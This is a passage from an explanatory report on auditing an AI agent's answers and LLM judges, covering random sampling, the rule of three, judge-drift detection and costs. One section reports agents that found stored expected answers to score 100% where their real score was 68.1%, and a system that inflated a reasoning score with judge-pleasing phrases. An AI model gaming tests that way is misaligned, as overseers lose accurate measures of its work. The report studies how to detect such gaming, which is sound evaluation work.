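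Employees therefore also need to read a random sample of the unanimous answers. Zhou and Lin tested both kinds of review on panels of three judges. Like repeated runs, judges on a panel can share errors. By majority vote, the judges accepted 42.7% of claims that contained a wrong number. The table shows the results when the same judges rechecked some of the claims against a trusted reference.

| Claims rechecked | Wrong-number claims still accepted | Accepted by all three judges and not caught |
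|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 20.1% |
| Those on which the judges disagreed | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| A random selection, at similar cost | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| All those accepted by majority vote | 0% | 0% |

Rechecking disagreements removed about as many errors as rechecking at random, but only random rechecking removed unanimous errors. When the claims contained a wrong name instead of a wrong number, rechecking disagreements removed more errors overall.

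Some benchmark teams already use both kinds of review. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems that involve several images, a senior reviewer settled disagreements between annotators. Senior reviewers also rechecked a random 5% of the new and edited problems every week.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, had a model examine 1,507 software-security tasks twice for faults in the task materials. The two rounds disagreed on 107 tasks, which experts settled. They agreed on the other 1,400, but because they used the same model and prompt, both could have made the same mistakes. Reviewers who had not seen the labels therefore rechecked 90 of those 1,400 tasks and overturned two of the labels.

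Both overturned labels came from a category that the audit had sampled heavily, so the unweighted error rate of 2 in 90 (2.2%) was too high an estimate for the full set. After weighting each category by its size, Ding and Wu estimated an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels in 1,400.

The shop can also use other warning signs to choose extra answers to read. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tested a risk score on verdicts where at least 80% of judges agreed. On all five benchmarks, the score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the alternatives did. Employees could read the riskiest unanimous answers first, but they should leave those extra answers out when they estimate the error rate from the random sample.

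An uneven sample can also make that estimate less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, compared with 2.46 when each group's share of the audit matched its share of the answers. A simple random sample of 200 would have given about 2.8. Stated confidence does not have to be accurate for this method to work, because it is only used to form the groups.

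### What an audit with no errors proves

Suppose employees audit 300 unanimous answers and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that all *n* audited answers are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*, and for 300 answers it gives an upper limit of about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and advised using it for samples of more than 30. If the employees found one error in 300 answers, the limit would be about 1.6%, and with three errors, about 2.6%.

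Even with an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, a system that gives 787 unanimous answers a day could give up to about eight wrong ones daily. Smaller samples give higher limits. Ding and Wu checked 40 of the 1,134 tasks that both rounds had labelled free of faults and found no errors, which gives a limit of 7.5%, or up to about 85 wrong labels. Tests can also miss rare errors altogether. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives a harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts, a test of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding none.

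The rule assumes that the employees never miss an error. If they miss half of the errors, finding none in 300 answers gives a limit on the error rate of about 2%. The limit also applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. If most of the 300 customers asked about opening hours, the audit provides little evidence about answers on exceptions to the return rules.

The shop may want a separate limit for each kind of question. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the sample sizes for making several such claims together. If an audit finds no errors, 29 answers are enough to show with 95% confidence that one group's error rate is at most 10%. Showing this for ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, takes 51 answers from each. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 299 answers for one group and 528 from each of ten.

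Employees already read every answer on which the runs disagree, so the audit can leave those out. If the shop wants wrong answers to reach at most 1% of all customers, and 78.7% of questions get unanimous answers, up to 1.27% of those answers can be wrong. The audit then needs about 235 answers with no errors, instead of 299.

### Mixing in questions with known answers

An audit can go out of date if the company behind the model changes the model. The shop can check for this by mixing a few test questions in with the live ones each day and grading the replies against the answer key. The test questions must not trigger real refunds, and they should include exceptions such as opened electronics. The shop should also replace some of them regularly, because developers may have fixed the agent's answers to those questions but not to similar ones.

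If the agent's score on these questions falls, the judge may have changed instead of the agent. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tells the two apart by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of old replies that people have already scored. Since the replies and the human scores stay the same, any lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

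Testing for such a shift after every new score causes many false alarms, because each test is another chance to be misled. An ordinary statistical test used this way raised an alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each new score multiplies it by

1 + λ(*g*₀ − *g*)

where *g* is the latest gap between judge and person, *g*₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is a weight chosen from earlier scores. A second total watches for a shift in the other direction. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that a total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore look at it after every score. Li raises the threshold when watching several totals at once.

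In 60 trials, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method correctly reported a changed judge every time. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt instead, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 trials.

### Two positions on what to trust

AgentStatus, which sells monitoring for AI agents, defends checks that need no expected answer. It tests agents from outside by looking for contradictions, changes over time and broken rules. If an agent tells one customer that refunds take 30 days and another that they take 60, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't have to know which.

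The company concedes that an agent can make the same error every time, break no written rule and pass all of these checks. It says nobody can catch such an error from outside without a source of truth. It proposes writing a new rule whenever someone discovers one of these errors and having experts grade a sample to estimate how many remain. In the headphones example, the new rule would require replies about opened electronics to say 14 days, which amounts to an expected answer.

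AgentStatus also says most wrong agents are unstable but gives no figures, and most of Claude's errors in Mehta's experiment were consistent. The concession applies less to the shop than to an outside vendor, because the shop has its own written rules and can check answers against them.

The company's criticism of model judges is stronger, because changing the order of answers or penalising length can reduce a judge's bias but does not supply missing knowledge.

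Wahi objects that a system that improves an agent automatically will exploit its judge's mistakes. Wahi would have the judge "demoted from oracle to advisor", with fixed programs taking precedence. In this design, a program first checks each proposed change, for example to make sure the agent's output will still be readable, and the reviewing model cannot overrule a rejection. The model then reviews the text of the change. Finally, the system reruns the test cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen.

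Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure from several months of running such systems, mostly on legal and commercial documents. They fall into four classes: biased judges, faults in the scoring software, wrong expected answers, and agents or systems that raised the score without doing better work. In one case, agents found stored copies of the expected answers and scored 100% on a test where their real score was 68.1%. In another, the system filled the agent's explanations with phrases that the judge scored highly. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems.

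Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't solve this. The judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of changes to its scoring rules, then rose to 51.9% when it had to write its reasons before its score. A model had written 39 of the 54 sets of reference scores, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

The shop could also use one of Wahi's safeguards, a test question that no agent can pass without cheating. A perfect score then means that the agent has probably seen the answers. For this question, the shop could invent a product and record an arbitrary return period for it as the expected answer.

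Wahi acknowledges the design's failures. The reviewing model is itself a judge, and six of the 13 interventions credited to the fixed programs over about 50 rounds reversed changes it had approved. The programs catch only the faults their authors thought of. In two cases they probably rejected changes that the system's own instructions allowed, because the limits in the programs and those in the instructions were written separately. The count of 13 may also overstate the programs' success, since it includes a broken set of instructions that Wahi says only a person had noticed.

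A larger weakness is that two of the ten test sets contain free-form answers, which a judge still passes or fails. For those two sets, the final rerun depends on the judge that the design is meant to restrain. Most of the test sets also have fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi did not compare the design with a simpler one.

Both positions need someone who knows the rule to solve the headphones problem. AgentStatus's checks would pass ten identical answers of "30 days", and so would a fixed program unless its author had included the 14-day exception. Fixed programs are still worth running first because they take little compute and give the same result every time.

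### What each check costs

Judge calls are usually the cheapest part. Li paid about $0.00156 per call to a strong judge and $0.000195 to a weak one, for inputs of around 600 *tokens* (the pieces of text that model companies charge for). An agent run can cost far more because the agent may read many pages. Running one of Wahi's test sets, which had 100 cases, used about 45 million tokens, while the models that proposed and reviewed the change used about 15,000.

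The next table shows the estimated cost of testing the shop's 1,000 questions, based on Li's price for a strong judge and assumed costs of 5 cents per agent run and $30 per hour of employee time.

| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 5,000 | $0.05 | $250 |
| Judge verdicts | 1,540 | $0.00156 | $2.40 |
| Expected answers, at five minutes each | 1,000 | $2.50 | $2,500 |
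| Human labels to check the judge, at three minutes each | 200 | $1.50 | $300 |

Grading each distinct answer once saves only about $5 compared with grading all 5,000 runs. The expected answers cost the most, but the shop can reuse them until its rules change.

A judge can also reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an agent's accuracy, but only if it is good enough. Choi and colleagues calculate the price per human label above which using the judge becomes cheaper than labelling a random sample by hand:

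price = *cD* / [√(θ(1 − θ)) − √*A*]²

Here *c* is the price of a judge call and θ is again the agent's true accuracy. *A* measures the uncertainty from estimating the judge's error rates, and *D* the uncertainty from the number of answers it grades. With the same symbols as in the Rogan–Gladen correction,

*A* = [θ√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) + (1 − θ)√(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀))]² / *J*²  and  *D* = *p*(1 − *p*) / *J*²

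If *A* is at least θ(1 − θ), using the judge never saves money, however expensive human labels are. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of an agent and a judge on multiple-choice questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Only six pairings could reduce the number of human labels needed, and their break-even prices ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 per label. No pairing could reduce it on questions with images.

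For the shop's agent, which has an accuracy of 81%, whether the judge can save money depends on the key. With the poor key, the judge's specificity is 69% and *A* is 0.171, which is higher than θ(1 − θ) at 0.154, so the judge can't save money. With the independent key, both of the judge's rates are 95%, *A* falls to 0.059 and the break-even price is about 1.5 cents. The formula leaves out the cost of writing the key and of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge, so the real saving would be smaller.

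When a judge is worth using, the shop has to decide how many answers people should label. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule that the best ratio of expensive labels to judge scores is inversely proportional to the square root of their relative price. Its expensive labels came from a larger model and cost about 16 times as much as the judge's scores. The study labelled 5% of its answers, but under this rule, labelling about 17% would have given the most precise result for the money. A human label costs the shop $1.50, nearly 1,000 times as much as a judge call, so the best share would be about 2% if everything else were equal.

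On live questions, employees' time costs more than the agent runs. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 questions a day like those in the example. Four extra runs per question cost $200, and reading the 213 disagreements costs about $320. This stops about 110 wrong answers, at just under $5 each. Auditing 20 unanimous answers costs $30 and finds about two errors, at $15 each. These errors cost more to find, but fixing each one also helps every later customer with the same question.

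The shop could instead have employees check every unanimous answer. Zhou and Lin calculate that looking up a reference for accepted claims is worthwhile if it costs less than 16–42% of the harm from accepting a false one. Half the claims in their tests were false, so the shop's threshold is lower. If a wrong answer costs the shop $20 and 10.2% of unanimous answers are wrong, each check saves about $2 on average and costs $1.50, so it is worth checking them all. Once fixes bring the error rate below 7.5%, a check costs more than it saves, and the shop can go back to auditing a sample.
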